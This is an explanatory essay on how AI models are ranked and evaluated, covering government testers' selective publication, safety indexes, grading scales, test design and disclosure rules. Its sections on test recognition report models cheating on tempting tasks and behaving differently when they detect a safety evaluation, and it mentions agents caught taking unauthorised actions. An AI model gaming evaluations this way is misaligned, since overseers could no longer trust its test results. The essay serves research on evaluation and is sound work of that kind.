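National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to pause its public reports in June 2026, according to Gizmodo, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the test results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office.

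The pause wasn't complete, because CAISI published two more assessments in July, both of Chinese models. The first, of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was hardly one-sided. CAISI (2026) called the model probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and found it about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched an American model only about four months older, which fits the UK institute's estimate for open models. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models, but seemed harder to hijack than other open Chinese models.

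The second assessment, of the Chinese model Kimi K3, was less even-handed about safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but they gave no results for how well its American rivals' safeguards work. They had tested the American models with safeguards turned off, to measure their full abilities, and noted that the public versions have them turned on.

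A government can mislead people by withholding results, even if everything it publishes is accurate. Suppose it tests ten domestic and ten foreign models and finds serious faults in five of each. If it publishes only the foreign results, the public will learn of five faulty foreign models and no faulty domestic ones.

Such a gap in the record could have causes other than national bias. American developers often give CAISI their models before release, under voluntary agreements, and may expect confidentiality in return. But the public has few other ways to see what CAISI found. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models list vulnerabilities the UK institute found but none that CAISI found. In May the Commerce Department also removed a section about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft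 from its website.

Members of both parties objected to the silence, partly because they wanted the United States to compete better with China. Senator Budd's office asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. The office praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese and American models and for helping businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

In August, Representative Ro Khanna complained in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. He asked why officials had blocked its reports and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. If the accounts he cites are right, the government was withholding results that would probably have embarrassed Chinese developers, which a simple bias against China would not explain.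 But Khanna did not ask for the same tests on American models.

Officials may have favourites among American companies too. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. CAISI's staff would struggle to seem neutral if they ranked Anthropic's models against OpenAI's, though none of this shows that they altered a score.

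### Testing by permission

Developers have a different kind of influence, because evaluators need their consent to test a model before its release. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, comparable American organisations did get access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. The British government said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had done pre-release testing on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

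Testing a model after release can still find faults, but it is a poor substitute for testing before release because customers may already be using the model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that government researchers had previously tested Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, and that the company changed its defences in response.

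A refusal also keeps the developer's model out of any comparison. If the UK institute had compared the newest American models that week, it could have included OpenAI's but not Anthropic's. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, so the institute couldn't buy access as an ordinary customer.

An evaluator that fears losing access might also soften its findings. The UK institute shows little sign of having done so. The Next Web reports that in August the institute's testers caught both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents taking unauthorised actions. But most readers could not tell if an evaluator had left something out to stay on good terms with a developer.

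Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos decision by arguing that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Such a law would remove the developers' veto, but officials would still choose the tests and decide what to publish, and the American experience suggests that they can be partial too.

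Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, test it for any fault and publish the result without asking its developer, Z.ai. The developer of a closed model can keep it from outside testers until release, or for longer if it sells the model only to approved customers. The public record will therefore tend to contain more faults in open models, many of which are Chinese, even if every evaluator is neutral.

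## Ranking models by safety and by danger

A buyer who wants help with mathematics can reasonably choose the top-ranked model, because even a mediocre one will solve some problems. But a safety ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is safe enough to use, which a buyer worried about safety needs to know first. In the invented example, Cedar ranks first for refusing dangerous requests, yet it still helps with 18 of every 100 such requests. If all three models became twice as likely to help, Cedar would still rank first.

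### First place with a C+

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades and ranks nine companies. The institute chose them largely for how capable their models are, so a small, careful developer is unlikely to appear in the index.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers (A is 4, F is 0), averaged them within each area, and averaged the six areas. The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

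| Company | Winter 2025 score (place) | Summer 2026 score (place) | Summer grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (6) | 1.32 (4) | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (5) | 0.88 (5) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (8) | 0.87 (6) | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (7) | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (7) | 0.47 (8) | F |
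| Mistral | not included | 0.33 (9) | F |

Alibaba Cloud rose two ranks even though its score fell. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta got a higher score, but a reader who saw only the ranks would think two companies had improved and four had stayed the same. The institute added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions, so the smallest changes mean little.

The letter grades prevent much of this misunderstanding. The reviewers graded against absolute standards, so a reader who learns that Anthropic came first with a C+ also learns that the reviewers weren't satisfied with it. The overall grades hide worse results in some areas. In existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first with a D+, and six companies got an F. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information helps make up for this D+ in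 its overall grade.

Letter grades exaggerate small differences near a boundary. OpenAI lost 0.03 points and dropped from a C+ to a C, apparently because a C+ starts at 2.3. One passage in the institute's text still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+.

The graders' strictness also affects the grades more than the order. A panel that worried less about advanced AI might have given every company a higher grade and left the order unchanged. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose credit for openly opposing the ban. The C+ is a judgement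 by informed people with known views, and a reader who disagrees with those views can still learn something from the order.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios this "shows that they care", though answering the survey is one of the index's indicators. Mistral didn't answer and objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as those on safeguards that a developer can maintain only while it runs the model itself. But Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, which sets out how a developer will handle dangerous abilities, and releasing open models doesn't prevent it from publishing one.

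The Future of Life Institute's index, like others that rely on public documents, can't always distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. The institute acknowledges this and says it has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

Some readers will remember a company's rank but forget its grade. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), an article on the index, opens by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". Those experts had compared nine companies and given Anthropic a C+. Krishan was criticising Anthropic, so even a company's critics can present a mediocre grade as high praise.

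Grades can also be relative. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing them with a reference built from the two safest small open models. A chatbot gets a Good if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference. A chatbot graded Good could therefore give unsafe answers 2% of the time or 10% of the time, depending on the reference. Only Excellent has a fixed standard, which is fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers. None of the 15 systems in the first published results, mostly models from 2024, reached it.

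### Safety scores that track ability

A ranking labeled "safety" can still mostly order models by how capable they are. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines benchmarks that researchers commonly use to measure safety for this problem. The title is the paper's term for presenting an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

They first took 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into one ability score for each model, using the weighted combination on which the models differed most. Among chat models, it captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the order of the models by ability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

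$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Suppose five models have the same order by safety as by ability, except that the first two are swapped and so are the last two. Four models' places then differ by one, so $\sum d^2$ is 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

MT-bench, which some researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with ability, and Chatbot Arena had a correlation of 0.62. The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so MT-bench was at least as good a guide to ability as a typical ability test.

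A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be useful to a buyer. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, they are safer in that respect, whatever the reason. The correlation matters more when deciding whether a developer deserves credit for working on safety, since the developer may simply have trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, and a random ranking would be unrelated to capability too.

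Several later tests found a much weaker link. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Arena rating. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best-rated models and also among the most inclined to act dangerously. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how 15 models apply human rights to people's circumstances, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol led on capability by 0.54 points. It scored 1.06 points higher than Kimi K2.6 on capability but barely higher on avoiding harm.

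The link between ability and safety scores can also change with the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.45 in absolute value) between ability and one measure of misalignment among 21 models, but almost none among 19 newer ones. Models of similar ability also had different safety scores depending on who developed them. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety and that a test can detect the difference, which is encouraging for safety rankings.

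A ranking that doesn't measure ability can still reward the wrong behaviour. If evaluators counted only refusals, a model that refused every request would come first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a Safety Index, launched on December 1, that also gives credit for answering harmless requests on the same subjects, though refusals count for more. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer.

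The ranking still depends on the weights. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 95%. In a weighted average, the second model scores higher, 88 to 83, if refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, but the first scores higher, 88 to 87, if it counts four times as much.

Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open models without any separate safety filters, because someone determined to misuse them could do the same. This is a sensible way to estimate the risk of misuse, but a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filters will get more protection than the ranking suggests.

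### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better, or just differently, in a safety test if it detects that it is being tested, whereas detecting a test does not change how hard a mathematics problem is.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models acted in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one moved its score substantially, in opposite directions. A safety ranking may therefore partly reflect how well each model guesses what the testers want.

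In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Claude Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result may be consistent with what Hsu and Arnesen found, since the line's mention of behaviour hints at the purpose of the test.

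The result is tentative, as peralice stresses, but it shows how a ranking could flip even if neither model were retrained. A rival that cheated 20% of the time in both conditions would rank above Fable 5.2 without the line but below it with the line.

Evaluators can't correct for this by assuming it affects every developer equally. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones in a few months. Rankings made before and after that change could differ even if the models' everyday conduct had stayed the same.

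Developers' own figures don't yet solve the problem. In an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for hardly estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell whether Mythos 5.2's safety scores are too high or too low.

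### Naming the dangerous and the unprotected

A ranking of models by danger may measure how much harm a model could do or how easily someone could get it to do harm. Suppose one model can carry out 60 of 100 cyberattacks but refuses 95% of requests for them, while another can carry out only 20 but refuses half. An ordinary user who requested all 100 would get about three attacks from the first model and ten from the second, so the first is more dangerous only if its safeguards are likely to fail.

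Readers could easily confuse a safety ranking with a danger ranking in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which names every model it compares. On a benchmark of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Some of the American models' safeguards were off, so the scores don't show what the public versions would do. GLM-5.2 scored lower, but CAISI warns that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

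A safety ranking also needs to give more than an order, because coming first doesn't make a model safe. In CAISI's separate results on safeguards, GLM-5.2 blocked more sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested but fewer than the American models. It would still come first in a ranking of only the Chinese models.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published six days later, was less open because UK AISI and CAISI did not name the leading American models in the text. On average, those models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Leaving out the names probably protected nobody, since CAISI had just published scores for named American models on the same benchmark. Naming Kimi K3 was useful to defenders, because the institutes published four days before the date by which its developer planned to let anyone download it.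 If every model had been anonymous, as in the UK institute's colour-coded results of 2024, nobody could have prepared for Kimi K3 in particular.

A list of poorly protected models has a more obvious drawback, because misusers can use it to choose where to start. How much it helps them depends on how many weak models there are. If three of ten models are weak, someone who tries them in random order will need 2.75 attempts on average to find a weak one, so the list saves 1.75 attempts. If only one is weak, the average is 5.5 and the list saves 4.5. Each extra attempt also gives a developer another chance to notice the misuse. The list therefore helps misusers most when nearly every developer has good safeguards. It also helps unskilled misusers more than experts, who can test models themselves.

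Because most buyers can't safely test a model's safeguards themselves, they can use the same list to avoid the weak models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, names four leading models and ranks their safeguards from least to most secure. It reports that the estimated cost of defeating these safeguards varied more than a hundredfold.

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a minimum standard based on defences that some developers already use. The standard gives developers with the weakest defences a fixed target and avoids some of the problems with judging a model's safety only against other models. FAR.AI also says that a top place shows only that a model withstood the attacks in the test, not that it is secure.

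When to publish should depend on whether the developer can fix the weakness. A company that runs its own model can often do so within days, so an evaluator can tell the company first and publish the model's name afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue for disclosure rules like those in cybersecurity, because researchers who find such weaknesses have no safe and reliable way to report them. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also publishes the names of vulnerable models. Waiting achieves less with an open model, since its developer can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. In both cases, an evaluator can publish the model's name and overall result while withholding details that would help someone repeat the attack.

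### Promises that depend on rivals

Comparison can also lower standards when a developer ties its own duties to what its rivals do. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, but later promised only to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

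There is a reasonable case for such clauses. Suppose a rival has already released a model that helps attackers, and OpenAI has an equally capable one. If OpenAI keeps its stricter safeguards, the attackers will use the rival's model, so the safeguards prevent little harm. OpenAI may also lose customers to a less careful company, which would leave it with less money and influence to improve safety elsewhere. And a weaker promise that a company keeps may be worth more than a strict one that it will abandon under pressure.

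But every developer can reason this way at once. Suppose three equally capable models have equally poor safeguards. If one developer improves its safeguards, attackers switch to the other two and lose nothing. They lose something only if all three developers improve. Each developer can truthfully say that its own effort would achieve little, and all three models stay unsafe. One of the institute's reviewers complained that under these clauses "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". The institute thinks this encourages a race to the bottom.

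The argument for the clauses is strongest when a rival's model really is as capable and as easy to misuse. But the developer that wants to relax its safeguards usually decides whether this is true. An independent ranking could let outsiders check the claim. It could also give the developer an excuse to relax its safeguards, since the developer could point to any rival ranked below it.

A regulator would create a similar problem by approving any model that was about as safe as one already on sale. If each new model could carry 5% more risk than the one before, the tenth new model could carry 63% more than the original. The regulator could prevent this drift by comparing every new model with a fixed reference or an absolute limit.

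Commitments that depend on what rivals do can also raise standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped. Such a commitment gives rivals a reason to agree, whereas a company that promises to relax its standards if rivals do gives them no reason to keep theirs. The institute objects that the companies haven't defined what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

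A ranking puts little pressure on the leading company to keep its promises when its rivals are weakening theirs too. The reviewers sharply criticised Anthropic for weakening its promise, and one said this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". But Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01 from the previous edition, and it kept first place by staying ahead of OpenAI, which had also weakened its promises.

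## Rules for comparing models fairly

Most complaints about rankings are about how they were run. Arena could answer one by publishing every private version's score, and CAISI could answer another by testing American chatbots for American propaganda. On a fourth view, therefore, evaluators may rank models as long as they follow certain rules. Other fields already have such rules. In 2006 the International Ranking Expert Group, set up by a UNESCO centre and an American research institute, agreed on the Berlin Principles, 16 rules for ranking universities. Organisations that compare washing machines and loudspeakers have ISO/IEC Guide 46, an international guide to comparative product testing. AI has no code that everyone accepts, but several evaluators have written their own policies.

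### Say who the ranking is for

The easiest rule to follow, from the Berlin Principles, is to state a ranking's purpose and the people it is meant to help. This protects readers whose needs differ from those the evaluator had in mind, such as the buyer who wants a coding assistant but would pick Birch from an equal-weights ranking.

MLCommons, the industry consortium that publishes the AILuminate safety grades, follows this rule well. It says that version 1.0 covers English text conversations with "a naive or moderately knowledgeable user" who has malicious intent or wants to harm themselves. A hospital can tell from this that the grade doesn't cover expert attackers. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) adds that the test consists of single requests and answers, so it may miss problems that develop over a long conversation.

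An evaluator should also state the purpose of a comparison before seeing any results. *PREP-Eval v1.0* is a pre-registration protocol in which evaluators record their goals and plans at the start. They can still change their goals later, but readers will be able to see that the results influenced the change.

### Fix the tests and weights first

An evaluator that has seen the scores can weight the tests to favour a particular developer. Committing to the tests and their weights in advance prevents this, but outsiders need proof of the commitment. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave no proof that a sceptic could check.

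In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a way to prove that a test's questions haven't changed without publishing them in advance. On PeerBench, their proposed testing platform, testers first publish hashes of the questions and answers. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. When the testers later reveal some of the questions, anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the questions are the originals. An evaluator could do the same with its weights, provided it added a random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise a developer could discover the weights by hashing every likely set.

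An early commitment doesn't help if the evaluator chose the questions unfairly. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two equally good models that each solve half of all possible questions. If the test contains only questions that the first solved and the second failed, the first will score 100% and the second zero. They see a related problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any other model. An evaluator should therefore explain how it selected its questions and could leave the models it used for the selection out of the ranking.

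The Berlin Principles ask rankers to display their weights prominently and limit changes to them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* displays its weights clearly, but the company changes them often. It has a better reason to do so than a university ranker would, because AI models can master a test within months.

An evaluator may also have a reason to hide the weights. Truong and colleagues discuss economic research in which an evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and chooses between them at random. A developer that doesn't know which skill will count more has a reason to work on both. But if the evaluator in the invented example chose at random whether to double the weight of coding or refusals, chance would decide whether Ash or Cedar came first. That would be hard to justify to readers or to the losing developer.

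Truong and colleagues recommend publishing a benchmark's design but keeping its content private. They count the method of combining scores as content, so their recommendation could also mean hiding how much weight each score gets. That seems a mistake for a ranking, because readers who can't see the weights can't tell whether the order suits their needs.

The case for keeping the questions private is much stronger. Five of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index are private, and they account for 60% of the total. But to test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers. In August Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial that keeps outside tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model in an encrypted environment, so that developers can't use the questions to prepare later models. MLCommons is one of its partners. If other developers adopt the method,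 evaluators could reuse private questions with much less risk.

### Count every entry

*The Leaderboard Illusion* proposes limiting developers to three private versions at a time on Arena, which would reduce the effect of luck but not remove it. If luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of three equally good versions will still be overrated by about 8 points on average, and a patient developer could enter nine versions in three rounds. The paper also proposes publishing every version's score, which lets readers allow for the remaining luck. A reader who sees scores of 1052, 1060 and 1069 for three similar versions won't take the highest at face value.

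Developers would lose some secrecy, since rivals could follow the progress of an unreleased model. The researchers accept that some reasons for private testing are valid. A reasonable compromise would be for Arena to publish the scores of all the other versions a developer tested once the developer releases one.

The researchers' proposal to retire equal shares of closed and open models, such as the bottom 30% of each group, has a drawback. If the closed models were better on average, Arena would have to retire some that were better than open models it kept.

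### Print ties as ties

An evaluator whose tests can't distinguish between two models should not rank one above the other. It can instead give each model a range of ranks or group the models into tiers. Times Higher Education similarly groups universities below 200th place into bands, such as 201–250.

Tiers are easier to read, but sometimes no set of tiers fits the results. Suppose three models score 1550, 1540 and 1530, and the evaluator can tell two models apart only if their scores differ by at least 12 points. The middle model ties with both of the others, but the top model is clearly better than the bottom one. Any line between tiers will separate two tied models, and putting all three in one tier will hide a real difference. Rank intervals avoid this problem by listing the top model as first or second, the middle one as anywhere from first to third, and the bottom one as second or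 third.

### Control how companies advertise the results

Grades are useful only if readers know what they mean. MLCommons ties each official AILuminate grade to a version of the benchmark, so a company can't pass off an old grade as a new one. But its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a grade of Good as a "competitive" level of safety in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable" level in another. The first claim is easier to defend. The UK's AI Security Institute judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe.

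MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* are stricter about what companies may do with a grade. A company that advertises one must state the system, the language, the benchmark's full name and version, and the date it looked up the result. It may not publish a grade from a practice test, compare its grade with results from another benchmark, or imply that MLCommons endorses the product. If it combines several grades into one score, it must cite each grade and explain the method.

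MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* apply similar rules to MLPerf, a benchmark for the speed of AI hardware. A company that compares two results must point out differences such as the number of chips, so it can't present a larger machine as a faster design. MLCommons owns the AILuminate trademark, so it can enforce its rules without waiting for a regulator.

The ban on unofficial results prevents a developer from running the practice test ten times and advertising the best grade. Its drawback is that, as written, it also prevents an outside researcher from reporting that a popular chatbot did badly on the test. MLCommons could easily make an exception for researchers who clearly label their results as unofficial.

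### Disclose money and access

The non-profit Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In September the Forum published an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that the leading AI companies should not own, govern, or have other significant business with such evaluators, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

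Arena would fail this test because it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Artificial Analysis might fail it too, since Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis* reports that the firm earns some of its money from private benchmarking for AI companies. The Forum didn't write the letter with leaderboards in mind, and a leaderboard that met the letter's conditions would need another source of income.

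An evaluator that takes developers' money should at least say so. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the Forum published in December 2025. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test, and it discloses in every public report whether the company paid. It also discloses which versions of the model it could test, how long it could test them, and whether it needed more access.

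Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. Its employment check misses pending job offers, so a developer could offer an evaluator a well-paid job during a test. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could fix both problems with stricter rules. His complaint that evaluators need developers to invite them back is much harder to answer, because readers can't tell from a disclosure form whether an evaluator softened a report.

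Readers also need to know who wrote the tests. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index that uses some benchmarks contributed by industry partners. Its launch partners include Nvidia and IBM, which also develop AI models. Artificial Analysis named the launch partners, so readers can check whether a highly ranked model comes from one of them.

Another rule, from product testing, is that testers should use the same product customers get. Consumer Reports buys the products it tests from shops, because a manufacturer might send an unusually good one. Similarly, Artificial Analysis registers accounts that don't reveal its identity, so that developers can't give it a better model than they give ordinary customers, according to the notes to a podcast interview with its founders (*Artificial Analysis*).

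### Allow a reply but not a veto

A developer should see its results before the public does, because it may notice an error that the evaluator missed. SecureBio sends developers its reports in advance and lets them identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. When SecureBio removes something, it says whether the removal materially affects the report's conclusions.

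Keeping test questions private makes it harder for developers to respond to their results. MLCommons won't tell developers which official questions their chatbots failed, so a developer might not be able to spot a marking error like Hugging Face's. MLCommons does give developers notice and a practice test with 12,000 questions in each language, which shows how each answer was classified. If the practice and official grades differ significantly, MLCommons will help find out why. This is a clever compromise, although it won't catch an error that affects both sets of questions.

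Waiting for developers to reply also takes time. The AI Security Institute estimates that its quickest automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Giving developers another two weeks to reply would at least double the total time. An evaluator could instead allow a few days for factual corrections and later add longer comments beside the published results.

Some errors will get through anyway, so the Berlin Principles ask rankers to publish in a way that allows corrections. Each correction should be dated and explained for people who relied on the old ranking. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is dated May 1, 2026, and was updated the next day, but it doesn't explain what changed.

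People who copy a ranking also need to date their copy. Raschka stores the date he collected Artificial Analysis's scores, because the company revises its tests and results. If his program can't fetch the new scores, it stops, so old results can't appear under a new date.

### Four policies side by side

The table compares the policies of three evaluators that publish grades or rankings with AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it.

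| | AILuminate | Intelligence Index | Arena | AEF-1 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form of result** | Five grades | Weighted score | Rating and rank spread | Report on one model |
| **Private questions** | All official questions | Five of nine tests | Visitors write their own | Some tasks |
| **Before publication** | Notice and a practice test | Tests from anonymous accounts | Private scores for unreleased models | Advance copy of the report |
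| **Industry money** | Sponsors could choose to appear in the first results | Subscriptions and private testing | Paid evaluations | Sometimes covers costs, always disclosed |
| **Corrections** | Answers questions about scores | Version history | Public changelog | Published errata |

SecureBio has the strictest rules about money, but it has an easier job because it doesn't rank models. Arena is the most open about uncertainty. The sponsors' option in AILuminate is a weakness because a sponsor is more likely to ask for a grade if it expects a good one.

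### What the law allows

An evaluator that follows every rule can still make a mistake, and the developer might sue over it. The best-known American case is *Bose v. Consumers Union*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. In 1970 Consumer Reports had written that the sound of instruments played through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". The engineer responsible for the test had heard the sound move along the wall between the speakers. The trial judge ruled for Bose because he thought the engineer must have known the sentence was false.

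The Supreme Court sided with the magazine. Bose had to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. A poor choice of words wasn't enough to prove that.

The decision gives American evaluators a good deal of protection, but the trial court had classed Bose as a public figure, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether the same standard protects reviews of every company's products. OpenAI would probably count as a public figure, but an unknown laboratory might not, and it might then have to prove only that the evaluator was careless. An evaluator that learned of an error and repeated it in the next edition would also have a much weaker defense.

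German law puts more weight on how the evaluator ran the test. In a 1975 case about ski bindings, the Federal Court of Justice gave product testers wide freedom as long as they test neutrally, competently and with an honest effort to be accurate. Under that approach, an evaluator who follows fair rules also has a good legal defence.

A developer may also try to prevent a comparison through its terms of use. MLCommons lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that qualified for AILuminate but don't appear in the results. It says the providers either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to leave their results out, but doesn't say which company did which. In the software industry, such bans are called DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose database tests annoyed Oracle in the 1980s. They can't be universal in AI, since Artificial Analysis regularly publishes results for models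 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Amazon's cloud terms have taken a milder approach, letting customers publish benchmarks that include everything needed to repeat the test. An evaluator that keeps its questions private would struggle to comply. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that forbid individuals to review what they buy. It is less clear whether the law protects an organisation that tests a model through a business account.

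When a developer refuses, the evaluator should name the missing model, as MLCommons does. Otherwise readers may assume that the evaluator overlooked it or that the top-ranked model beat it.

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a newspaper announces, "Google's Gemini is the number one AI for science." The reporter has read Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which reports how well models did on a test of interpreting scientific images. Artificial Analysis gave each model 161 tasks, three times each. Gemini 4 Carbon led because it got 103 tasks right all three times, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 101.

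A lead of two tasks is very weak evidence that Gemini is better. Only the tasks on which the two models' results differed help show which is better. If there were 20 such tasks and Gemini won 11 of them, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 82% of the time. Even if the models differed on only two tasks and Gemini won both, one of two equally good models would win both half the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60%, six or seven tasks behind Gemini. That gap would be clear evidence of a difference only if their results differed on fewer than about ten tasks, which is unlikely in a set of 161.

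The headline also turns a test about images into a claim about science in general. It leaves out the date and the effort settings, which were "high" for Gemini and "max" for Astra. The scoring rule also matters because, according to Artificial Analysis, the models solved similar numbers of tasks and differed mainly in how consistently they solved them.

Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, a ranking of models on questions about US immigration law, words its result better. It reports that Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first with 75.44% as of October 28, 2026, and gives the names and scores of the next two models. Readers learn the test, the date and the size of the lead. A margin of error would improve the result, because two decimal places suggest great precision when one of the 262 questions is worth nearly 0.4 percentage points.

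A version of the Gemini story that meets the rules might read:

In a test of reading scientific images published on November 6, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 103 of 161 tasks right on all three attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 101. The gap is too small to show which is better. Artificial Analysis, which ran the test, also sells services to AI companies.

### Costs and caveats

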